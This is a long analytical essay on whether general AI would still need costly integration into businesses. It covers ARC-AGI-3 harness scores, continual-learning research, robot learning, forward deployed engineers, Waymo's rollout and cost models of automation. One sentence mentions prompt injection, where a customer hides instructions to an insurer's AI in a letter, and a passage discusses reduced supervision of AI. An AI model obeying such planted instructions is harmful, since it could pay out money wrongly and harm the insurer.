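OpenAI had explained in July why memory makes such a difference. A reasoning model writes out private thoughts before each move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded those thoughts after every move and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI kept the thoughts and had the software summarise older material, which is called *compaction*. With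 both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

Memory improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

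Other harnesses contain knowledge about the games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but it still scored 0% on another. The researchers who built such harnesses had seen only a few of the games, and their strategies didn't carry over to the rest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness designed to contain as much human intelligence as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. Building it was domain-specific R&D, so the score mostly measures its builders' ability.

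OpenAI's settings are different because any customer can use them for any task, and OpenAI didn't develop them for these games. Chollet accepts such settings but rejects harnesses made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize says the difference between its two harnesses is memory. The 99.9% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with such games, and the 62.7% is better for comparing companies. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading because the 7.8% comes from the standard harness.

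The adapter result is some evidence against the applications view. A large gain depended on engineering around the model, but the supplier did that engineering once and every customer can use it.

### Had the models practised?

A developer could have trained its model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model in its reasoning correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never gave the colour code. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the answers, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, little in the real test is new to the model.

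Keeping most of the new games private makes it hard for a model to memorise their solutions, but models can still practise on puzzle games in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained its gain. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. It did worse than its predecessor on another game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out about six weeks later.

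If Astra did practise, it used far more experience than its moves in the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as learning efficiency, but counting moves leaves out what a system did before the game began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that such a test may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. People also bring experience to the test, since they have handled objects all their lives and many have played video games.

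The score also doesn't account for the cost of running the system. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each they completed.

An insurer would want to know whether Astra would learn claims handling as quickly as it learned the games, whatever it had practised beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in spring 2026 that reasoning models do well only where they already know the field and get exact feedback on their answers. If Astra had no special practice, its success weakens the claim that models must already know the field. It doesn't weaken the claim that they need exact feedback, because every game has fixed rules and shows the player when a level is complete. Claims handling doesn't always provide such feedback, since a handler may never learn that she underpaid a customer who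 didn't complain.

### What a model remembers tomorrow

Even Astra's learning may not last beyond the game. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, classify the model as an early form of AGI but acknowledge that the learning they observed was confined to one session. A job such as claims handling requires workers to retain what they learn for months.

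Worked examples in the prompt teach a model only for one session. In *Context Rot* (2025), the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they also became less reliable with longer inputs, even on very simple tasks. Compaction makes room in the prompt by replacing earlier text with a summary, but the summary might record that an insurer settled a dispute with a plumber and leave out the plumber's name.

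Another method is to let the model write notes, which its harness saves and adds to later prompts. Notes can last for years, people can read and correct them, and any other model can use them. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that completed all 25 public games and wrote manuals for them. With these manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash raised its score from 37 to 96. The figures come from a software vendor, and the manuals covered the same games that Gemini played. Still, new employees benefit in the same way from good instructions left by their predecessors.

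Notes can also mislead a model, which may record a guess as a fact and rely on it from then on. *Continual Harness* tries to prevent this by having the agent grade each note from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. Repeatedly rewriting notes can also make them worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, describes an agent that kept rewriting its notes on how to use simulated phone apps. After 60 rounds, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round it shortened them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had managed without notes. Zhang and colleagues had better results when the agent added and edited separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

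A model may need only one sentence in a file to learn that a particular plumber charges for rooms he never entered. That answers part of Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models can't learn the small facts of a workplace. But an insurance adjuster who can tell from photographs how long a wall has been wet may be unable to write down how she does it, so a model would probably have to learn this skill through changes to its weights.

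### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning can make a skill permanent, but it may damage other skills, because a network uses many of the same weights for different things. Researchers call this damage *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. When they then taught it to add two, it soon got the add-one sums wrong.

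Large models still lose old knowledge when they are trained on new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general questions it had been able to answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots that uses only a few slots for any piece of text. They updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly compared with ordinary text. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

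Another promising method trains a model to retain what it can learn from a prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model an expert's worked example and used its answers to teach a copy that hadn't seen the example. This changes the copy less than training it to imitate the expert's exact words would, because the model's answers are already close to what the copy would have written. One model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method also partly answers Byrnes's worry about models that train on their own output, since the expert's example supplies new information.

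Some systems change their weights for a single task and then discard the change. This method, called *test-time training*, greatly improved results on ARC's first set of puzzles in 2024. The system makes variations of the few examples in a puzzle, trains on them briefly, and then answers. The best such system solved 53.5% of the private puzzles. Discarding the changes protects the original model, but it also means the system can't use what it learned from one puzzle on the next.

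Lasting updates are already practical in some commercial products. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that several times a day it was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor can do this because it gets feedback within seconds, from hundreds of millions of requests a day. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year can't do the same, whatever training method it uses.

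None of these experiments has a model decide, over months in a real job, what is worth learning and how to check it. Lin's and Shenfeld's teams chose the lessons and tested the results, and Cursor's engineers designed the reward. Methods for changing the weights are improving, but people still have to run the kind of project that continual learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

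Robots are a harder test because they can't learn their work from text alone. A modern robot model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it mainly on *demonstrations*, in which a person guides the robot through a task, often by remote control.

Models that control robots have become fairly good at working in new rooms. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that hadn't appeared in its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom. The training included about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in about 100 homes. These made up 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from sources such as other kinds of robots and images from the web. With about 100 homes in its training, the model did nearly as well in a new home as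 a version that had trained in that home. But the jobs were familiar kinds of housework, so the experiment shows much more about new rooms than about new jobs.

Skills can also carry over between machines. In September 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform some tasks on a humanoid robot even though people had demonstrated them only on a pair of arms fixed to a table. Engineers had trained the model on both machines, so the humanoid was not completely new to it.

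New tasks usually need new demonstrations. Google said that Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller model released in June 2025, could learn a short task such as zipping up a lunchbox from 50 to 100 demonstrations. When Physical Intelligence published the code for π0, an earlier model, it said that between 1 and 20 hours of data had been enough for a variety of tasks. A company could collect that much within a week, but π0 had already trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Another company, Generalist, said in November 2025 that it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours.

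Robots can improve with practice after learning from demonstrations. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence had its robots attempt tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry while people stepped in to correct mistakes, then retrained the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots then finished more than twice as much work per hour. The company organised all of this practice, so it was more like a development project than an apprentice's practice on her own.

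### Language models at the controls

A more direct test is to have a model control an unfamiliar robot, as in Byrnes's example of a person who learns to steer one within hours. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office, which included finding the right package and noticing that the person who wanted it had moved. People controlling the same robot completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model completed 40%. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical space did no better. The study is a year old, and models of that generation could barely play ARC's games, so today's models may well do better.

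Anthropic's Project Fetch, from August 2025, tested whether a language model could help people with an unfamiliar robot. Eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams, and each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors, which required choosing between conflicting instructions online. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball fully autonomously, though the team with Claude came much closer.

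This experiment was small, with four people on each side and one robot. It measured how much a model helps beginners with development and integration work, so it is more relevant to the automated-development view than to whether an AI can learn to use a new body.

### What these results say about Byrnes's design

The single-design view is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, so the failures of today's models can't refute it. Byrnes predicts many of those failures. Today's robots need hours of demonstrations for each task, which fits his belief that current methods learn inefficiently but is equally consistent with every possible method needing them.

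The successes are harder for him to explain. He expects language models to struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data, but Astra learned 55 private games with fewer moves than people typically need. He can reply that Astra may have practised on similar games and that it loses what it learned unless somebody saves it. Both replies may be right, but good notes could preserve what Astra learned and make the second much less important.

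Astra's behaviour with programming tools also makes it harder to separate Byrnes's view from the automated-development view. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols. One general model had learned the game within a single session by carrying out a small development project. The distinction between the two views wouldn't matter to a customer who only wanted the game finished, but it would matter for a job such as folding laundry, where a program is hard to write and a learner has to get most of its knowledge from practice. A robot that learned such a job from a few minutes of its own attempts, and still knew it a month later, would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view than any score on ARC's games.

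## Would an AI that learns like a worker still have to be integrated?

If an AI could learn an office job from a few weeks of practice and still know it a month later, the home insurer would no longer need a development project to get its burst-pipe claims settled. Somebody might still have to connect the AI to the payment system, change the office's procedures and get approval. Steven Byrnes expects this integration work to disappear as well, because companies take on capable newcomers all the time. When an insurer hires an adjuster, it gives her a laptop and a password and asks a colleague to help her, but it doesn't rewrite its software.

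### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) called such an AI a *drop-in remote worker*. It would join a company like a new hire, exchange messages with colleagues, use the company's software and work on its own for weeks to finish a large project. He expected something like this by 2027, but warned that his forecast was very uncertain.

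He thought models lacked three things. The first was knowledge of the company. He compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read any documents or talked to anyone, and he suggested that a very long prompt might give a model what a person picks up in the first month. The second was time to think. He equated 100 tokens with a minute of human thought, which makes a 40-hour week about 240,000 tokens, but GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens. The third was the ability to use a computer as a person does.

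Models have since improved most on the second and third. The agent that trained a small Google model to write code worked for over nine hours, recovering from a timeout and a crash. On OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, Anthropic's first model for operating a computer completed about 15% in October 2024, compared with about 72% for people. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as people, although the test's organisers had revised some tasks in between. Models are still weakest on knowledge of the company, because they depend on notes and summaries to remember what they learned last week.

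Aschenbrenner also predicted that the economic value of AI would jump suddenly, which he compared to a sonic boom. Models that fall short of the drop-in worker need "tons of schlep", by which he meant tedious work on procedures and software, before a company can profit from them. That work may take longer than building the better model. If the insurer needs 18 months to integrate today's model, and a drop-in worker that needs two months of onboarding appears after a year, the drop-in worker will be settling claims in month 14, four months before the older project is finished. The jump would come when many companies are in this position.

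The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the two projects are separate. Nubank's engineers advised building connections to a company's systems first because those connections outlast each generation of models. An insurer that has already decided what an AI may see and what it may pay could give the drop-in worker the same permissions, while a competitor that waited would still have to make those decisions. The jump would then be smaller and would come earlier at companies that had done the tedious work.

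### Working through the screen

Programs usually exchange data through an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that programmers have defined in advance. An insurer's policy database may be thirty years old and have no API, so connecting a model to it could take a separate project.

A model that can use a computer avoids some of this. Its harness sends it a picture of the screen, the model replies with an action such as "click here" or "type this policy number", and the harness carries it out and sends a new picture. The database needs no changes, because the model uses the same screen that was designed for people.

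This way of working is slower than using an API, and mistakes add up. If settling a claim takes 40 actions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 67% of claims without a mistake. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, it completes about 96% of claims without an uncorrected mistake. Working through the screen therefore becomes much more useful as models become more capable.

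Even then, the insurer might want an API for payments, because each payment order can then carry a unique number to prevent double payments. A model that pays through the screen and sees an error message has to work out whether the money has gone. Old systems and security rules also held back the agents of five teams in Pan and colleagues' study. Screen control helps with old systems, but a security rule that forbids access to a file applies to the screen too.

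### What a skilled new employee still needs

New employees are easy to integrate partly because companies and governments have spent a very long time developing systems for people, such as standard contracts, job descriptions, spending limits, professional licences and courts. An AI can use some of these as they are, but others depend on the worker being human.

| What the newcomer needs | Effect of greater ability |
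|---|---|
| Connections to software | Removes many of them |
| Access rights | Leaves the decision unchanged, though setting them up is quick |
| Unwritten knowledge | Speeds up learning it |
| Trust | Speeds it up, mostly |
| Supervision | Reduces it, and could remove it if people allow that |
| Legal responsibility | Leaves it unchanged |

In a few minutes, the insurer could give an AI the same *access rights* as a junior adjuster, but those rights are suited to the speed at which a human works. An adjuster who can pay up to $5,000 without a second signature and misreads the rules may overpay ten customers before somebody notices, while a thousand copies of an AI making the same mistake could overpay ten thousand. The insurer would need new limits, such as a maximum on what all copies together can pay. It would also have to guard against *prompt injection*, in which a customer hides instructions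 to the AI in a letter. A more capable model may be harder to fool, but somebody still has to decide how much money it is allowed to pay out.

An AI that learns like a person would pick up *unwritten knowledge* faster than a person, since it could question every adjuster in the company and share the answers with all its copies. But the adjusters would have to find time to answer, and they may not be able to explain everything they know. Some knowledge comes only from waiting to see which settlements lead to disputes.

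*Trust* depends on a record of good work. If an AI settles 3,000 claims without a serious error, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the AI's rate of serious errors is below one in a thousand. An adjuster who settles eight claims a day needs a year and a half to build that record. An AI that handled all of an insurer's 100,000 claims a year would need 11 days, plus the time it takes for errors to come to light. But the insurer would have to trust the AI with all those claims before it had a record, and the supplier might replace the model a few months later. When Nubank moved its agent to a newer model, the agent stopped looking up customer data. A human adjuster's way of working doesn't usually change that suddenly, and she has a job and a reputation to lose.

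How much *supervision* an AI needs is partly a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, mainly because a poorly controlled system would make too many errors to be profitable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, points out that AI may come to make fewer errors and that companies will be tempted to give it more freedom. If so, companies will have less commercial reason to supervise AI as models improve, and supervision will depend more on regulation and on what the public will accept.

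*Legal responsibility* doesn't depend on ability. Many American states require claims adjusters to hold a licence, which a model can't do however well it knows the rules. The insurer is also responsible for unfairly refusing a claim, whether a person or a program made the decision. Legislators could change the licensing rules quickly, but improving the model wouldn't change them. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation and social choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

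In the model of insurers' R&D, the integration cost *F* would therefore fall a lot, but not to zero. The remaining cost would mostly be that of making decisions, which is hard to predict because one insurer may take an afternoon to make a decision that takes another two years.

### Engineers placed with customers

The companies that build the leading models currently spend heavily on people to integrate them. Much of that money goes on *forward deployed engineers*, who work inside a customer's organisation. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, describes them as software engineers who alternate between the customer's teams and their own company's product teams. The data-analysis company Palantir developed the role, and until 2016 it had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers.

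AI has made the role much more common. Orosz reports that hiring rose sharply in 2025 because companies needed help integrating AI. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had more openings for such engineers than ever before, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, a *Barron's* article carried by Mint.

The two largest laboratories set up separate businesses for this work within a week of each other. On 4 May 2026, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a firm founded with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The firm, now called Ode, is for medium-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that don't have the staff to do the work themselves. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as part of a $1.5 billion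 venture with about 160 senior engineers.

On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with 19 partners and more than $4 billion. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which brought its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The *Barron's* article in Mint estimates from LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions that the two laboratories had about 800 such engineers by mid-November, most of them hired within the past year. Neither laboratory publishes a number.

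Eight hundred engineers can visit only a small share of customers. OpenAI alone counts more than a million businesses that have adopted its products, so most of them must be integrating AI themselves, paying a consultant to do it, or using AI in ways that need little integration.

The laboratories are therefore also training other companies' engineers. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). The trainees already know how to program. ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* reports that they first work through a simulated project, from choosing a use for AI to security review and handover. Those who pass spend 12 weeks leading a real project at their own organisation.

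Anthropic writes that using Claude in a company's main operations takes "hands-on engineering and deep familiarity with how each business runs", which suggests that a firm can't simply drop today's models into a job. Anthropic has an interest in selling engineers' services, but an even stronger one in selling a model that doesn't need them.

The boom doesn't show whether the need for integration will last. It came as models were improving quickly, which fits the economists' prediction that better general technology makes users invest more in applying it. It fits Aschenbrenner's prediction equally well, because he expected a lot of tedious integration just before the drop-in worker arrived. The spending doesn't show what the laboratories expect, either. Anthropic's training programme costs about $10,000 per engineer, and one successful project could pay for that long before 2030. Some of the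 money is also meant to keep customers. An analyst quoted by Mint describes the laboratories as rushing to win customers before models become interchangeable, because a bank that has rebuilt its operations around one supplier won't leave easily.

According to OpenAI, a typical project begins by looking for where AI would be most valuable. The engineers and the customer's managers then pick a few procedures, and the engineers build systems for them, test them, and connect them to the customer's data, tools and controls. Coding agents can already do some of the building, and a model that operates software through the screen would need fewer connections. Managers would still have to agree on which procedures to change, although AGI in Byrnes's sense could at least propose them.

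Palantir's history suggests that a company can turn part of the work into a product. Its engineers noticed what customers kept asking for, and Palantir built it into software it could sell to others. But Palantir created the engineers' role about two decades ago, and customers still wanted such engineers after the company had repeated this process many times.

The total number of engineers is a poor measure of how much work each project needs. If a claims project takes six engineers three months in 2026 and one engineer two weeks in 2028, the work needed per project is disappearing, even if cheaper projects become so popular that the total number of engineers doubles.

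### A lot more code and a little more software

Surveys of adoption can't settle this, because they mostly measure whether people use AI, not what they had to change to use it. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of firms, about 4% said they used AI in September 2023 and about 10% two years later. When the bureau then asked about use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods and services, the share was about 18%. An insurer counts as a user whether AI settles its claims or only drafts its advertisements. Measures of how much people use AI are more useful. Second Thoughts repeats a finding from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

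Software development shows more clearly what happens between a gain in ability and a finished product, because programmers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with data from Microsoft, its owner, on when each developer began to use AI tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

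Most active developers may now use some AI tool, so a fair comparison group is hard to find. The economists compared each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Other things can change in a year, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the tools arrived, and the effects grew when companies released better models.

The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. A commit is a recorded set of related changes. A pull request is a request for other people to review changes and add them to the project. A release is a version packaged for users.

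| Measure | Change after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage as the work gets closer to users. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for missing human effort. With one stage and equal weights, their kind of formula becomes:

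output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code, human effort and output all start at 1, doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by a thousand raises output only to 1.26, which is the limit for code alone. Doubling both code and human effort would double output. The extra effort needn't come from people, however. If AI could review code as well as it writes it, this limit would rise.

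The economists also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may take time to find them.

A release isn't a perfect measure of output either, since one release may contain many more improvements than it used to. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. If an insurer's coding agent wrote a tool for checking plumbers' invoices, the tool would probably never appear in an app store or on GitHub's public pages. So we can't use the study to estimate how many such tools companies have gained. Its results fit the automated-development view up to the point where somebody has to check the work, decide to release it and persuade others to use it.

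### A driver for existing roads

Self-driving cars are the longest trial of a machine that takes over a person's job without a redesigned workplace. A car from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drives on ordinary streets and follows signs and signals made for people. It is a drop-in replacement for a human driver, and its development began about two decades ago.

Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero's three hours of chess training with the field trials at each stage of Waymo's development. Engineers studied what went wrong on the road and improved the software, which let the cars drive in harder conditions, where different things went wrong. Waymo also used simulators, but they could include only situations that somebody had thought of or recorded. Few people would have predicted, for example, that idle Waymo cars would gather in a parking lot at night and keep honking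 at one another.

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. San Francisco and Los Angeles followed in 2024, and Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Late that year, passengers in three regions could also travel by freeway. The Miami service opened in January 2026, about 13 months after Waymo announced it.

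Starting service in a new city takes Waymo far less time than it did in the first one, but it still takes work. People first drive the cars to map the streets. Specialists then sit behind the wheel while the software drives, and employees ride without a driver before the public does. Waymo needs depots, chargers and cleaners, and it trains local police and firefighters to deal with a car that has no driver. In California it needed permits from two state agencies, and airports have their own rules. The permit New York gave it in August 2025 covered only tests with a person at the wheel.

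Experience on the road also kept revealing faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. The software could handle a dark signal and had done so well enough one at a time, but many cars still sent requests for confirmation to Waymo's remote staff, and the requests piled up while the cars stood in the road. This problem became clear only when a real power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at once.

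Greater ability has reduced some integration work but hardly affected the rest. A better self-driving car needs less testing in each city, but it still needs a permit and a place to park. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Miami the same afternoon, both because she learns in a general way and because Florida recognises her Arizona licence. An AI that learned as she does would still lack that legal recognition until legislators granted it.

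Insurance claims should be easier in some ways. A wrong payment can usually be put right, unlike a fatal accident, and software needs no depot. But the cars had one advantage, because streets in Miami are much more like streets in Phoenix than one insurer's unwritten rules are like a hospital's.

### Must learning wait for deployment?

Waymo's history would be a good guide to the rest of the economy if AI generally had to learn each job by doing it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to do so inside real organisations. This limits the speed of progress, because developers have to wait for the experience to accumulate and customers don't like being experimented on.

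Cotra thinks practice elsewhere could replace most of that experience. She suggests that after ten million attempts at video games, a model might learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 examples of long, realistic work instead of ten million. At 100,000 claims a year, the insurer would need a century to receive ten million claims, but only about five weeks to receive 10,000.

So the dispute is about how well skills transfer, and Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against his view. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in very few moves, but that doesn't show that its skills transfer to open-ended work. In the training experiments, practice in one field helped most with subjects that models already knew well, and those don't include an insurer's unwritten rules.

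They also disagree about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from ability, and thinks it matters most where mistakes are expensive. That is why he found AI more useful for writing research reports than for shopping. Cotra suspects that models lack only one or two general abilities, especially noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If she is right, reliability could improve in many jobs at once, without each employer collecting huge amounts of data. The insurer example shows how this could happen, since catching nine out of ten mistakes raised the success rate over 40 on-screen actions from 67% to 96%. But a model can catch only the mistakes it can recognise, and one that detects a mistyped policy number may still miss that it has treated a customer unfairly.

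Narayanan named some results that would change his mind. One was a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or talking to a client and drafting an effective legal complaint. Another was an agent reliable enough to do the shopping, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect high costs to last. He would also have been impressed by a general assistant that, by 2026, could send emails and book flights without special preparation. Waymo doesn't meet the first condition, because its development relied heavily on driving on real roads. The demand for placed engineers suggests that business agents, at least, still need a lot of preparation.

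Cotra's main worry was that AI companies might not yet try hard to meet these conditions. They could do just enough product work to keep investors happy, use their models mainly to speed up AI research, and later release a system that learns almost any job quickly. Narayanan agreed that some executives had described such a strategy, but thought they had been forced to put more effort into products than they wanted. The deployment businesses of 2026 are evidence for his view, although a company with billions of dollars can pursue both products and faster AI research.

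Integration is also easiest inside an AI company. The company controls its own software and permissions, its staff know the model well, and it doesn't need an outside customer's approval to let the model write code or run experiments. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI systems in these companies were leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. An insurer might not see any of this from outside, and its first AI adjuster could still lack access to the insurer's systems.

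## How does the answer change forecasts?

Forecasting when AI will handle insurance claims, design work and bookkeeping requires knowing what each new use costs once a general model exists. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, used invented numbers in 2023 to explain why. If each task, such as translating documents or driving cars, needs its own $1 trillion project, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion. If a developer can instead spend $999 billion once on a general model and then adapt it to any task for $1 billion, the same 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion.

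Automating the first task costs $1 trillion in both cases. If the next task costs another $1 trillion, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If it costs $1 billion, they will go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett therefore expected automation to arrive nearly all at once.

### One lump or many small advances?

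Barnett was correcting Drexler's account of AI as many separate services, which Drexler wrote just before foundation models became common. Barnett still expected specialised products, because a small model made for one job is cheaper to run.

Barnett expected the change to take time, since each new model is only somewhat more general than the last. He guessed that going from a few valuable tasks to almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continue and their effects multiply, the increase would take about four and a half years at Barnett's lower figure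 and about nine at his higher one.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that progress comes in lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research showing that innovation in general consists mostly of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. He once proposed using citations to test whether AI is different. If its progress were unusually lumpy, a few machine learning papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, but the spread of citations looks much the same in every field. Hanson admitted that the test would fail if citations depended on a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely. He also wasn't impressed by AlphaGo Zero, because one large advance, like one large earthquake, is weak evidence of how often large ones happen.

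In the same conversation, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then makes that date hard to defend, but his argument about small advances doesn't depend on it.

Barnett and Hanson could both be right, because they mean different things by a lump. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson points out that Drexler was writing about lumpy tasks, while Hanson writes about lumpy innovation. Barnett's example is about lumpy costs. A foundation model may result from thousands of small improvements and still make many tasks cheap at once. One reader of Hanson's blog compared this to the first nuclear bomb, because the improvements leading to it produced no explosion individually but together produced one equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

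If nearly every job depends on the same few abilities, the number of jobs AI can do could jump when those abilities reach roughly human level, even if they improved smoothly until then.

We can roughly estimate how sudden such a jump would be from the work-task study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that models' average failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, leading models' success rates on text-based tasks will range by 2030 from 88% for the tasks that take a person longest to 97% for the shortest. A failure rate of 12% has to halve twice to reach 3%, which takes about five years. An employer who insists on 97% could therefore hand over the shortest tasks about five years before the longest. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing may slow. Even so, five years would be quick compared with the switch to electric factories.

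### A model with 10,000 tasks

Barnett doesn't specify what the $1 billion per task pays for. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 10,000 tasks are worth at least $1 million each to whoever automates them, and each tenfold increase in that minimum leaves a tenth as many tasks. Then 1,000 tasks are worth at least $10 million each, 100 are worth at least $100 million, and one is worth at least $10 billion. In the model, companies automate a task when doing so is worth more than it costs.

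At first, every task costs $100 million to automate, of which $90 million pays for development and $10 million for integration. The table shows what happens when these costs fall.

| Case | Cost per task | Tasks automated | Share of the value of all 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | $100 million | 100 | 50% |
| Development becomes 100 times cheaper | $10.9 million | 917 | 74% |
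| Development becomes free | $10 million | 1,000 | 75% |
| Total cost falls to $1 million | $1 million | 10,000 | 100% |

The automated-development view predicts that development will become roughly 100 times cheaper, which would raise the number of tasks from 100 to 917. In Byrnes's single-design view, development costs disappear altogether, but this adds only 83 more tasks if integration still costs $10 million.

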